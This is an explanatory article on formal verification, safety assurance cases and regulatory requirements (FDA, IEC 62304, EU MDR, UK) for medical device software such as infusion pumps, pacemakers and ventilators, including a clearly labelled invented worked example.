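The Mechanical Ventilator Milano was designed, certified and deployed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its developers used no formal method because they lacked the time and the skills. In *Developing a Prototype of a Mechanical Ventilator Controller from Requirements to Code* (2021), Bombarda, Gargantini and colleagues examined whether a formal approach would have been feasible. They began with a high-level model of the main operating modes and developed it into a prototype of part of the control software. Their work shows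 that the method can produce such software, but they did not face the emergency deadline that was one of the original obstacles.

A mechanical lung ventilator was the shared case study at ABZ 2024. One team used FRET, a NASA tool that translates requirements from a restricted form of English into logic. A requirement might be "when no breath starts, the controller shall within 10 seconds deliver a breath". The form has a separate place for the timing, so an engineer can easily see when a deadline is missing. *Counterexample-Guided Interval Weakening* (2026), which deals with loosening time limits in requirements, cites the team's formalisation.

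### How the devices compare

| | Pacemaker | Shared dialysis case | NIDUS | Ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Public, from the manufacturer, with tolerances | Public, written for researchers | Developers' own control table and risk log | Public, written for researchers |
| Patient model | Essential | Blood flow and volume only | None | Needed where the patient starts breaths |
| Real product | Older product's specification, code on a test board | No | Yes | Prototype based on a certified product |
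| Part of a regulatory submission | No | No | Yes | No |

Whether an analysis needs a patient model depends on the rule being checked. The pacemaker's loop passes through the heart, so engineers cannot find it by studying the device alone. The NIDUS rules concern syringes, valves and alarms, so the analyst could check them without modelling a baby. The proofs therefore do not show whether the baby's blood pressure will stay stable during treatment.

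The pacemaker studies went further technically, but NIDUS was the only one of these projects to present its analysis to a regulator. It relied on the developers' existing documents and on a specialist who joined briefly. Harrison and colleagues attribute much of their success to the control table, and many devices have no equivalent. They found such a table less relevant to the infusion pumps they had studied earlier, which have few fixed sequences like the dialysis cycle.

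## The safety assurance case

A safety assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a device is safe for a stated use. It explains how the documents produced by the methods described so far, including hazard tables, model-checking results, test logs and usability reports, support that claim. Without one, a reviewer has to work out how these documents fit together and whether they show that the pump is safe. The FDA recommends including a safety case in applications for infusion pumps.

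### Claims, arguments and evidence

The FDA names three elements of a safety assurance case. A claim is a statement about a property of the system, such as "the pump warns staff before its battery runs out". Evidence is information such as test data, analyses and expert opinion. The argument explains why the evidence is good enough to support the claim. *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices* (Weinstock and Goodenough, 2009) compares this to a trial, where a jury will doubt an argument without evidence but also needs an argument to see what fingerprints have to do with the defendant.

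Long arguments are hard to follow in prose, so engineers often draw them in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly and colleagues developed at the University of York. The diagram is a tree with the main claim at the top:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Rectangle | A claim, worded so that it is either true or false |
| Parallelogram | The strategy for splitting a claim into smaller ones |
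| Circle | An item of evidence, such as "bench test results" |
| Rounded rectangle | Context, such as the type of patient |
| Oval marked A | An assumption |
| Small diamond under a symbol | A part that the engineers still have to develop |
| Small triangle under a symbol | A placeholder to fill in for a particular device |

An argument can start from safety requirements or from hazards. Weinstock and Goodenough use the example of a requirement that a pump's alarms go off between 10 and 15 minutes before the battery runs out. Tests with old and new batteries, under light and heavy loads, could show that a pump meets this requirement, but not that 10 minutes is long enough for a nurse to reach the pump or that anyone will hear the alarm. If the argument starts from the hazard that treatment stops because the battery is empty, each of these points becomes a claim that needs its own evidence.

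Starting from hazards also avoids claims that no pump can satisfy. "The pump delivers the prescribed amount" is false whenever a tube is blocked, because the pump cannot clear the blockage. An alarm that calls a nurse can satisfy the claim "the possibility of an incorrect dose has been mitigated."

### A worked case: overdose by bolus

The following small case is for an invented PCA pump, and all the results in it are invented too.

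```
Claim 1: Overdose by bolus is adequately controlled
  Context: adults on a surgical ward; 1 mg bolus,
           6-minute lockout, limit of 8 mg in any hour
  Assumption: these settings are safe for the patient
  Strategy: argue over each way a bolus can cause an overdose

    Claim 2: The software never commands a bolus too soon
             or a total above the limit
      Evidence: model-checking result

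    Claim 3: The pump delivers what the software commands,
             to within 5%
      Evidence: bench test of 300 boluses on ten pumps

    Claim 4: Wrong settings are caught before the infusion starts
      Evidence: usability study with 40 nurses

    Claim 5: Only the patient presses the button
      (not yet developed)
```

The model-checking result supports claim 2 for every order of events in the model, and the bench test covers the motor, which model checking does not. A reviewer also has to combine the two results. If the software allows 8 mg in an hour and the pump can deliver 5% more than commanded, the patient can receive 8.4 mg. To keep the real dose within 8 mg, the engineers have to set the software's limit at about 7.6 mg. A reviewer who read the two reports separately could easily miss the need for this lower limit.

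In the usability study, 38 of 40 nurses entered the right settings, and the drug library blocked the other two entries. Because nurses sometimes enter the wrong settings, claim 4 is about catching errors. The evidence for it is still weak. At the same error rate, a hospital that starts 1,000 PCA infusions a year would have about 50 wrong entries. If the library permits boluses up to 2 mg, a nurse who enters 2 mg instead of 1 mg gets no warning.

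The study may also be biased. Drawing on an FDA document about use-related hazards, Weinstock and Goodenough list several possible sources of bias. Participants may be more capable, better motivated, or more recently trained than ordinary users. The staff collecting the data may help them, and the manufacturer's sponsorship may influence them. Weinstock and Goodenough suggest turning each possible bias into a claim that the manufacturer has to support, for example "training was no more recent than ordinary users would have had".

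Claim 5 has no evidence yet, and the diagram shows this gap. A relative could still press the button for a sleeping patient. The engineers might add warning labels and a breathing monitor, and would then need evidence that these work.

### The confidence argument

The strategy in the worked case succeeds only if claims 2 to 5 cover every way a bolus can cause an overdose. The FDA recommends a separate argument, which it calls a "confidence case", to show that the hazard analysis is complete.

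For the invented pump, the engineers could compare their list with the FDA's hazard tables. One entry in the tables gives corrupted bolus records as a cause of excessive boluses. The pump needs those records to enforce the lockout, but none of the claims covers their corruption, because a model checker normally assumes that memory keeps its values. The engineers' list also omits the surge of drug when a blocked tube clears. They would add both to the safety argument and record in the confidence argument where they looked and what they found.

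Lee and Sokolsky (2013), in *Understanding Evidence*, a talk on lessons from the generic PCA pump, recommend separating the safety argument from the argument about how much confidence its evidence justifies. For example, tests that exercise nearly all of a program's code provide the same kind of evidence for the same claim as tests that exercise half of it. The safety argument has the same structure in both cases, but the more thorough tests justify more confidence. Lee and Sokolsky accept traceability as evidence that the requirements are complete, although it cannot reveal an unlisted hazard. They leave open what evidence would show that a control is adequate.

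*A systematic approach to justifying sufficient confidence in software safety arguments* holds that safety arguments typically have some weaknesses and proposes a method for finding them while building the confidence argument. Measuring confidence is harder. In *Assurance Cases in Model-Driven Development of the Pacemaker Software*, Jee, Lee and Sokolsky (2010) wanted to quantify the assurance that each kind of evidence provides, but concluded that the methods of the time did not allow it and that even ranking the alternatives was often difficult.

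### How a proof enters the case

A model-checking result looks like the strongest evidence in the worked case, but it supports claim 2 only together with several other claims. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2024), in *PLACIDUS*, use a standard argument with four parts. Applied to the invented pump, it looks like this:

| Claim | Possible support | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents the pump's behaviour | Conformance tests, measured delays | The real pump responds more slowly than the model |
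| The formula expresses the requirement | Independent review, replayed scenarios | The formula limits boluses but not the basal flow |
| The checker found no violation | The tool's output | The engineers ran it on an old version of the model |
| The checking method is sound | A second tool, published proofs about the method | A bug in the checker |

The proof is evidence for only the third claim. In a similar example from a 2025 paper, Murphy and colleagues use expert opinion to support the correctness of the formula and the method. Two earlier cases show how the other claims can fail. The deadline Kim proved did not hold on the Baxter pump because the model left out the pump's delays, and a formula copied from Kansas State University's dose rule could have passed even while the basal flow took the patient over the limit.

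In *Assurance Cases for Proofs as Evidence*, Chaki, Gurfinkel and colleagues address the same gap for programs that come with a mathematical proof of their behaviour. They propose a standard argument that a proof is free of "proof hazards", because a proof about a program's mathematical meaning is useful only if the program behaves that way when it runs.

### Argument patterns for pumps and pacemakers

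Weinstock and Goodenough worked out the part of an assurance case that covers programming the pump. Their imaginary pump had a drug library and barcode readers and was based loosely on the generic infusion pump from the University of Pennsylvania and the FDA. They argued separately that the caregiver programs the pump accurately and that the settings suit the patient and the drug. For accuracy, they relied on barcode scanning where possible, a keypad design that prevents double presses, and procedures such as a second check by another caregiver.

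Weinstock and Goodenough also rely on error logs. Regular reviews of the logs show a low rate of programming errors and few or no problems from key bounce, the fault behind the Alaris SE recall. But the logs contain only errors that someone discovered. A nurse who pressed 4 once and finds 44 on the screen may assume that she typed it, so a bouncing key could appear in the log as a user error or not at all. Later in the same report, they warn that a history of few problems is only indirect evidence that a hazard is under control. They also support their claim about key bounce with design documents and keypad tests.

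Their recommendation was to publish model arguments for different kinds of device, which manufacturers could reuse. The Pennsylvania group produced one from its work on the PCA pump. Ayoub, Kim and colleagues, in *A Safety Case Pattern for Model-Based Development Approach*, support the claim that an implementation is correct in three ways:

- The engineers verified the model.
- They used a well-established method to turn the model into code.
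- They validated the finished implementation.

The group calls this the "from_to" pattern. For the second part, Lee and Sokolsky suggest correctness proofs or evidence that the code generator is reliable. For the third, they add reasoning about the model's assumptions. Kim and colleagues produced all three kinds of evidence for the PCA pump by model checking, code generation and conformance testing. The third part is essential because the missed deadline in Kim's study was found only by taking measurements on the pump.

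Lee and Sokolsky also treat failures as evidence, since a requirement too vague to turn into a formula points to a problem in how the team collected its requirements. The proofs did not cover most of the 97 requirements for the generic pump, and a safety case that mentioned only the 20 successes would hide this.

Jee and colleagues applied the same kind of argument to pacemaker software that paces and senses only in a ventricle. They claim the software is acceptably safe because it meets its requirements within a stated timing tolerance. They support this by arguing that the model has the desired properties, that the code generation is correct, and that the code has the properties too. They assume the hardware is reliable and the designer extracted every important safety property from Boston Scientific's specification.

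The safety case depends heavily on the second assumption. Jee and colleagues list three basic medical requirements, one of which is that the heart must not beat too fast. They check that the model never gets stuck, that the pacemaker never waits longer than the permitted interval, that a longer limit applies after a natural beat, and that the pacemaker does not listen for new beats for a short period after each beat. None of these four properties prevents the pacemaker from firing too early. If the short period is 300 milliseconds, a pacemaker that fires as soon as the period ends would drive the heart at 200 beats a minute and still satisfy all four. The published model does not have this fault because it waits for the full interval, but the safety case would still appear complete if a later version did.

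Two branches of the argument are also less independent than they look, because both rely on tests of the code. Jee and colleagues had to change the generated code by hand for their processor, and they use tests to support the claim that these changes did no harm. They use tests again to show that the finished program has the desired properties. Poor tests would weaken both branches. The tests ran on a simulator of the processor and covered sequences of two heart events.

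Other groups have drafted arguments for related systems. Feng, King and colleagues (2014) built a high-level argument for a closed-loop PCA system. *Towards safety case integration with hazard analysis for medical devices* mentions a draft case by Larson for the Open PCA pump and a pattern by Jones and Taylor that uses data from a manufacturer's hazard tables.

### One case for a family of pumps

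Manufacturers often sell a pump in several versions, such as with and without a display. Writing a separate assurance case for each would mean repeating most of the argument. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, built one partial case for a whole family of pumps. They started from a published model of the CARA resuscitation pump and marked the parts that belong to five optional features. The valid combinations of these features gave 20 pumps.

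The safety case's main claim is that the pump stops giving the drug immediately when an alarm goes off. A search of the model lists every alarm and the pumps that have it, and the argument then makes a separate claim for each alarm, labelled with the pumps it applies to. A model checker that can handle all versions of the pump together checks these claims. The published example is the alarm that goes off when the dose rate breaks a hard limit. Only pumps that check the infusion rate have this alarm, and the checker found no violation in any of them.

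The researchers formalised the steps of the argument as templates and used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the underlying theory. For instance, a template that splits a claim about all alarms into a claim about each alarm on a list is valid only if the list contains every alarm. With this rule proved, an engineer who uses the template needs to show only that the list is complete.

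The proof does not show that the formulas correctly express the safety requirements. For the dose-rate alarm, the formula requires that the pump's next state is never "normal infusion". If the model has another state in which drug flows, such as a bolus, the formula would allow the pump to enter it. It would also allow normal infusion to resume two steps after the alarm. Murphy and colleagues note that they still needed evidence that the formula was correct.

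They then changed the family. They added a feature that lets users program the infusion, with a new alarm for unsafe rates, and gave every pump with a display a history of past infusions. The family grew to 25 pumps, and the tool worked out what each one needed:

| Pumps | What happens to the existing case |
|---|---|
| Old versions without a display | All the evidence still applies |
| Old versions with a display | The engineers must repeat the model checking |
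| New versions with programmable infusion | The engineers must extend the argument, including for the new alarm |

Manufacturers change their software often, and Weinstock and Goodenough predicted that a safety case would let reviewers focus on the parts that a change affects. The 2025 study gives a method for identifying those parts, but the method has only been tried on a small case that the researchers designed to test it. The tool does not automatically check that engineers have used templates correctly. Murphy and colleagues want to test it with engineers in industry.

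### Do assurance cases work?

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer asked to show that a pump is safe will collect reasons why it is safe, whereas in a hazard analysis the engineer has to ask how the pump could hurt someone.

Supporters can reply that a good case includes a search for faults. Weinstock and Goodenough want manufacturers to list the possible defects in each item of evidence and deal with each one. The FDA tests the arguments it receives against data from pumps already on the market, and suggests that manufacturers do the same. These measures help most when the person looking for faults did not write the case. Jee and colleagues reviewed their pacemaker case repeatedly within their own group until they saw no significant unaddressed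 risk, yet it still has no claim about pacing too fast.

Another criticism is that no one has specified what a case must contain. *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases Pros and Cons* points out that safety cases originated as a general framework for many fields, not specifically for software, while established branches of engineering often follow very prescriptive rules. Because the FDA leaves the format to the manufacturer, two companies with similar pumps can submit very different arguments, and a reviewer has to learn each one. Jee and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford, subtitled "The case against safety-cases", as evidence that a badly structured case can make a review harder.

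As a remedy, Wassyng, Singh and colleagues later proposed keeping the safety case but building it from templates for particular kinds of product, which could themselves serve as standards. They observe that standards for medical devices often describe the development process instead of setting acceptance criteria for the product. An infusion pump template might require a claim about the total dose over time and specify what evidence would be acceptable, so a manufacturer could not omit that claim.

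Weinstock and Goodenough expect a reviewer who knows a pattern to check only its assumptions and evidence, not the whole argument. This saves time, but a flaw in the pattern could then pass unnoticed in every application that uses it. The FDA encourages manufacturers to reuse earlier structures, but asks them to make sure those structures fit the new device.

An assurance case can also contain bad reasoning. A 2006 paper by Greenwell and colleagues, which Weinstock and Goodenough recommend to reviewers, classifies the fallacies found in real safety arguments. Weinstock and Goodenough also list circular reasoning, such as defining an acceptable error rate as whatever rate the hospital has recorded, and incomplete arguments, which split a claim into cases but leave one out. Murphy and colleagues' checked templates guard against missing cases but cannot prevent false premises.

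The weakest part of the argument for safety cases is the evidence that they improve safety or speed up reviews. Weinstock and Goodenough gave good reasons to expect faster and more accurate reviews, but did not measure speed or accuracy. They reported in 2009 that the FDA and industry were discussing a pilot for early adopters, and warned that forcing manufacturers to use safety cases without their support would probably fail. In its 2014 guidance, the FDA offers advice based on its experience of reviewing safety cases and reports that manufacturers benefited from discussing theirs early, but gives no figures for the time saved, the faults found or the effect on recalls.

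Practitioners report practical obstacles to using assurance cases. Participants in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) stressed the need to share knowledge between industries, and the study concluded that companies also have to change their processes and organisation to make cases easier to write and analyse. Such studies record opinions of the method and do not measure how well it works.

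An experiment could test whether safety cases help reviewers find faults. Researchers could plant known faults in a regulatory application for a pump, give it to one group of reviewers with a safety case and to another without one, and compare how many faults each group finds and how long it takes. A third group could receive a persuasive safety case that omits one hazard, to test whether a well-organised argument makes reviewers less likely to notice what is missing.

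## How regulators judge claims about device software

Before a pump goes on sale, someone outside the company has to accept the manufacturer's claims about it. In the United States this is usually an FDA reviewer. In the European Union it is an assessor at a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has designated to assess medical devices. Both can ask for evidence about the software, but neither has a rule for how much weight to give a formal proof.

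### A comparison with an older pump

The FDA sorts devices by risk into three classes, from Class I (lowest) to Class III (highest). Recalls are numbered in the opposite order, so a Class I recall is the most serious. Infusion pumps are generally Class II devices, and their manufacturers normally submit a 510(k), which compares the new pump with one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The FDA clears the new pump if the two are substantially equivalent. A pump that is part of a Class III system needs premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show directly that the system is safe and effective.

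Suppose a company wants to sell a PCA pump with a touchscreen and chooses its own older keypad model as the predicate. Both pumps have the same intended use, but the touchscreen and its software are new technology. The company therefore has to supply data showing that the new pump is as safe and effective as the old one and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. The FDA recommends a table comparing the pumps, including their flow accuracy, how long each takes to raise a blockage alarm, and which patients each is for.

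The legal test compares a new pump with an old one. If the old pump's dose limit blocks boluses but ignores the basal flow, as in Kansas State University's specification, a new pump with the same rule is no worse on that point. A proof that the total dose never exceeds the limit would show that the new pump is better, which the law does not require. However, the FDA also recommends an assurance case covering the hazards themselves, so a reviewer can still ask how the company prevents an overdose through the basal flow.

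The same process applies to updates. The FDA expects most changes to a cleared pump to need a new 510(k), because they could significantly affect its safety. Since the end of 2022, the law has let manufacturers avoid this for changes they can foresee. The manufacturer includes a plan in its application that describes the changes and the tests they must pass, and can then make them without applying again. The agency's device centre posted hypothetical examples of such plans in October 2026, according to its news page, FDA's *CDRH New* (2026).

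### What goes into the application

The FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), which also contains the agency's hazard tables, is the main source of advice for pump makers. Besides the assurance case, it recommends static analysis of all software in the pump system. It does not specify a tool, so a company could use either a bug finder or a sound analyzer. It does not call for a formal model.

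The FDA is more specific about unresolved anomalies, the known defects that a company leaves in the product. Take the alarm queue with the missing brackets, in which the ninth alarm overwrites another part of memory. If the manufacturer wanted to ship the pump with that fault, the FDA would expect it to:

- describe what a user would see when the fault occurs
- give its location in the code and explain how to fix it
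- search the rest of the code for the same mistake
- trace every part of the program that uses the faulty code
- explain why the fault could not harm anyone

The last item would be easy to supply for a misspelled message on a service screen, but very hard here because the overwritten value might be the flow rate.

The FDA also wants manufacturers to check whether safety controls, such as stopping the motor when the pump detects air, create new hazards. The four questions it recommends for this closely follow the unsafe control actions in Leveson's STPA, and the agency cites one of her books. STPA applies these questions to every command, whereas the FDA recommends them only for safety controls.

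The application should also include a study with representative users that confirms the interface design. If a pump recommends doses, the FDA asks for the formula, clinical data or another justification for it, and tests showing that the software calculates it correctly. If simulated use cannot resolve a safety question, the agency recommends a clinical study. It treats infusion pumps as significant-risk devices, so a company needs FDA approval before starting one.

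The FDA can also inspect a manufacturer's factory before clearing its pump, particularly if the technology is new, if nobody has inspected the site in the past two years, if the last inspection found problems, or if the company is applying to correct failures in a pump already on sale. The law lets the FDA withhold clearance when a breach of the quality rules is substantially likely to create a serious risk to health, and the agency has concluded that breaches involving infusion pumps meet this standard.

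The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) is the current guidance on software documentation. It replaced 2005 guidance that had three "levels of concern" and put pumps in the highest. According to Innolitics' *2023 FDA Guidance* (2023), there are now two documentation levels, Basic and Enhanced, and the FDA says that infusion pumps should generally follow Enhanced. The level applies to the device as a whole (Hogan Lovells, *FDA device software premarket submission content guidance re-categorizes documentation requirements*).

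Enhanced documentation is for devices in which a software fault could probably lead to death or serious injury, judged before the manufacturer adds any protection. At the Basic level, the manufacturer describes its testing and supplies the plan and results for tests of the complete system. At the Enhanced level, it adds the detailed software design and the plans and results for tests of individual units of code and of units working together. The manufacturer could include a proof about a unit, but the FDA has not said that a proof can replace the unit's tests.

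### Binding rules and recommendations

In FDA guidance the word "should" marks a recommendation. A manufacturer can choose another approach as long as it satisfies the law. A pump maker therefore deals with a mixture of duties and advice:

| Item | Status |
|---|---|
| Statement, with data, of how the pump resembles or differs from others on sale | Regulation |
| Quality management system | Regulation |
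| Reports of deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | Regulation |
| FDA approval before a clinical study of a pump | Regulation |
| Cybersecurity plans and a list of software components, for connected pumps | Statute |
| Assurance case, static analysis, account of unresolved defects | Recommendation, 2014 |
| Enhanced documentation | Recommendation, 2023 |

The assurance case might have become a binding requirement for infusion pumps. When the FDA announced the final pump guidance in the Federal Register, it described the 2010 version as a "special control" draft. Special controls, such as those for automated insulin controllers, are binding. The final 2014 version is ordinary guidance, which binds neither the agency nor the public.

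A recommendation still influences companies, because a company that ignores it has to persuade the reviewer some other way. If competitors submit assurance cases for their pumps, few companies will want to be the first to leave one out. This pressure also discourages formal methods, because a company that submits a proof instead of the expected tests departs from the recommendations and risks a delay. The company can reduce that risk by asking the FDA for feedback before it applies.

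Neither guidance changed in substance in 2026. The FDA still listed the pump guidance as final in September, and its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* contains no new document for pumps. Two years earlier, in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2024(FY2024)*, the agency invited comments on whether to revise or withdraw guidance issued in 2014, among other years. The device centre's updates from August to 25 November 2026 list no replacement for either document. They include *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions*, posted on 3 August, which is relevant to the user study in a pump application.

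### The quality-system rule and cybersecurity

A larger change in 2026 concerned how companies work. The trade magazine 24x7's *FDA updates medical device cybersecurity guidance* reports that since 2 February, the FDA's Quality Management System Regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management at device manufacturers. The old US rule already required companies to plan designs, verify them and control changes. The new one largely replaces its wording with that of the standard, which many other countries use. Hogan Lovells' *FDA device guidance agenda* calls the new rule a major step towards global harmonisation. FDA inspectors can now read a company's internal audit reports, which the old rule kept from them.

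For a pump's software, the rule requires a controlled process and records of verification, but lets the company choose its methods. The FDA issued draft guidance on 27 October 2025 about the quality-system information that certain applications should contain, according to the FDA's *FY 2026 Real Time Report*. The pump guidance still defines "design requirement" by reference to a part of the old rule that ISO 13485 has replaced.

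Cybersecurity is the area where Congress requires specific evidence about software. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in force since 2023, covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Many hospital pumps can meet this definition because they receive their drug libraries over a network. The manufacturer must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and provide a "software bill of materials", which lists every commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software component.

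The list of components lets a manufacturer find out quickly whether its pump contains a library with a known flaw, but it does not show that the pump is secure. Espinosa's *Infusion Pump Cybersecurity* advises pump makers to analyse attacks that alter a dose, tamper with the drug library or bypass the checks on a wireless connection. Espinosa runs a consultancy that sells this kind of work, but each of these attacks would defeat a protection that a safety case relies on. For example, a proof that the pump enforces its hard limits is of little use if an attacker can change them.

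According to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), the FDA revised its cybersecurity guidance in February 2026 to match the new quality rule. The revision was a "Level 2" update, a category for minor changes and clarifications.

### IEC 62304 and its three safety classes

IEC 62304 is the main international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. The FDA recognises it, so a US manufacturer can declare that it conforms to the standard instead of describing parts of its development process from scratch. The standard sorts software by the worst harm that it could contribute to, and *Embedded Sensor Systems in Medical Devices* summarises the classes. The main demands build up as follows:

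| Class | Worst harm | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| A | No injury | Development plan, written requirements, tests of the whole software system, release and maintenance records |
| B | Injury that is not serious | Also an architecture, checks of each software unit, and tests of the units together |
| C | Death or serious injury | Also a detailed design of every unit and its interfaces, stated methods and tools, and stricter criteria for accepting a unit, such as how it handles faults and memory overflows |

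The software that controls a PCA pump's motor would normally be Class C. A company cannot justify a lower class by arguing that the software is very unlikely to fail, because the standard requires companies to assume that it will. The company can, however, argue that something outside the software prevents the harm. For example, if an independent hardware device cuts off the flow before an overdose becomes dangerous, the remaining harm may be minor and the software may fall into Class B. The FDA's documentation level disregards such protections, so the same pump could have Class B software and still need Enhanced documentation.

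A manufacturer can also divide the software into parts with different safety classes. The screen that shows past infusions might be Class A if a fault in it could not disturb the motor control. This can save a lot of time and money, since *First experiences with the implementation of the European standard EN 62304*, an account of applying the European version to a radiotherapy unit, found a major difference in time and cost between Classes A and B. The standard does not prescribe a development model. It covers third-party components whose origins the manufacturer cannot fully document.

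IEC 62304 governs a company's software development process. The company sets criteria for a unit, checks the unit against them, and records the result. It may check by test, review or proof. Conformity does not show that the requirements are right. A team could conform fully and still build a pump whose dose limit ignores the basal flow, because every unit would meet its design and every test would match the written requirement.

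IEC 62304 dates from 2006 and was amended in 2015. Its second edition is late. A member of the drafting team, quoted in Jama Software's *Webinar Recap IEC 62304 Edition 2*, says that an earlier attempt stalled because the main parties could not agree. The current attempt produced a committee draft in 2025, which drew almost 1,500 comments. The committee's official plan (IEC, 2026) gives 2028 as the publication date. In July 2026, however, the Johner Institute, a German consultancy, reported that the working group would next issue a second committee draft and that publication might slip to 2029.

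The early 2025 draft would replace the three classes with two levels of rigour, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). Level I roughly corresponds to Class A, and Level II covers B and C. Some members of the German committee want to let companies keep distinguishing B from C within Level II. Otherwise, the motor control of a PCA pump would share a level with software that could cause only a minor injury, and the company would have to justify any difference in effort between them.

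Under the new edition, companies would also plan their methods in proportion to the risk. The specification behind it gives a range from pair programming, in which two programmers work at one computer, up to "formal review methods", which are structured reviews by people, not mathematical proofs. But a company that has to justify its methods in a development plan could explain there why it proved the bolus logic correct and only tested the history screen.

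### The same pump in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts devices in Class I, IIa, IIb or III. Its Rule 11, which *Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety* discusses, covers software that informs decisions about patients. Software that drives a device takes the device's class, which for a pump is set by Rule 12. Under that rule, a powered device that gives medicines is Class IIa, or Class IIb if the way it gives them is potentially hazardous given the substance, the part of the body and the method. An opioid pump is therefore Class IIb. Rule 22 puts closed-loop systems in Class III if their measurements largely determine the treatment, so an automated insulin system can face a stricter route in the EU than in the United States.

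The manufacturer compiles a technical file showing that the pump meets the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, and does not have to name a predicate. Under these requirements, a device that supplies a substance, such as a pump, must keep the amount accurate enough for safety and must prevent or indicate dangerous errors in that amount. Its software must follow the state of the art in development, risk management, verification and validation. The file must contain the verification and validation results, but the regulation does not specify their form.

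A notified body audits the company's quality system and reads technical files. For Class IIb devices, it must read the file of at least one representative device from each group, but not of every product, so a given pump may go on sale without anyone outside the company having examined its software. For pumps that give medicines, the notified body must also generally send its assessment of the clinical evidence to an EU expert panel, which can issue an opinion. Some changes to existing devices are exempt from this step. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the manufacturer can apply the CE mark.

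A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one listed in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. *Pathways, technology and the patient* describes IEC 62304 as harmonised, which was true of the 2006 edition under the older EU directives. The Johner Institute reports that the current version is not harmonised, although it considers that version the state of the art. A working group at CENELEC, a European standards body, intends to prepare the annexes that would allow the EU to list the second edition. Until the EU lists that edition, conformity to IEC 62304 is strong evidence in the EU but does not bring the legal presumption.

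Since 28 May 2026, manufacturers have had to use the first parts of Eudamed, the EU's device database, which cover companies, products, certificates and market surveillance. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the regulation, partly by replacing the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews. Such a proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states agree to it. Many older pumps are not yet under the regulation, because those with certificates under the previous directives can stay on sale until the end of 2028 if their makers meet certain conditions.

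### Great Britain

Great Britain still uses rules based on those older directives, under which an opioid pump is also Class IIb. A manufacturer can have a UK approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body, assess the pump for a UKCA mark. Alternatively, it can rely on a CE mark and register the pump with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Under the timetable set in 2023, CE-marked devices that meet the current EU regulation can enter the market until June 2030. Devices certified under the directives can do so until June 2028 at the latest.

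The main reform adopted has, since 16 June 2025, given manufacturers stricter duties to collect safety data and report serious incidents for pumps already in use, including CE-marked devices. In 2025 the MHRA also set out plans to rely on approvals from other regulators, including the FDA, and to consult on accepting CE marks indefinitely. These plans would make the British decision depend even more on assessments made elsewhere, and on how much weight those assessors gave to a proof.

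### What weight a proof receives

A manufacturer can submit a formal proof to any of these regulators. The FDA accepts analysis as evidence in an assurance case, IEC 62304 does not prescribe a verification method, and an EU technical file can include any verification result. But none of them specifies which tests a proof can replace, how a reviewer should judge the proof tool, or what the manufacturer must show about how well the model matches the code.

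Civil aviation has rules on these points in DO-178C, which lists objectives for aircraft software at each level of risk, and its supplement DO-333 (2011), which explains how to meet some of them by proof. The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false, and the developer must justify every assumption. A developer who proves properties of source code must also show that they hold for the compiled program. Under those conditions, proof can replace tests of individual units, and the developer gives other evidence in place of the usual measure of how much code the tests exercised. Some tests must still be run on the real computer, as were the tests that revealed the late boluses on Kim's Baxter pump.

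Three standards from other fields specify where a formal proof fits, which IEC 62304 does not. *High-Assurance Separation Kernels* (2017) reports that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends formal methods at its top level, and that the Common Criteria, a scheme for evaluating computer security, requires them at its top level. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), the car standard ISO 26262 lists formal verification among its methods for checking software units, along with inspections and static analysis.

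A proposal published in September 2026 tries to fill the gap. Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Safety for SaMD*, go through IEC 62304 clause by clause and add formal methods to each stage. Applied to a pump, the main steps would be:

| Stage | Usual evidence | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Coding rules, methods and tools | A list of the properties to prove and the assumptions behind them |
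| Units | Tests against acceptance criteria | Proofs that the code meets its contracts, and sound static analysis |
| Integration | Tests of interfaces, deliberate faults | Model checking of the design, and an argument linking it to the code |
| Whole system | Tests on the real hardware | Checks of deadlines and doses against a model of the pump and patient |
| Release | List of known defects | List of properties that remain unproved |
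| Later changes | Repeat tests | Repeat the proofs that the change affects |

Most of these steps have precedents in pump research. The Minnesota group used contracts, the Pennsylvania group used timed models, and Murphy and colleagues worked out which evidence remains valid after a change. The link to clauses that manufacturers and auditors already use is new. The list of unproved properties would be particularly useful to a reviewer, who can't tell from a count of known defects what the company never examined.

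The authors have a commercial interest in the idea. They include the chief executive, chief technology officer and an engineer of Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, and two co-founders of Assurea. Employees of Baxter Healthcare and Fresenius Medical Care, which make medical devices, also contributed. The proposal does not apply the method to an actual device, estimate its cost or report any regulator's reaction.

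Malhotra and colleagues overstate the approach when they write that it ensures a device that "will never compromise a patient's life". They later concede that a proof covers only the properties someone wrote down, holds only under the recorded assumptions, and applies to the code only as far as the model matches it. The later passage is right, as the gap in the Kansas State dose rule shows.

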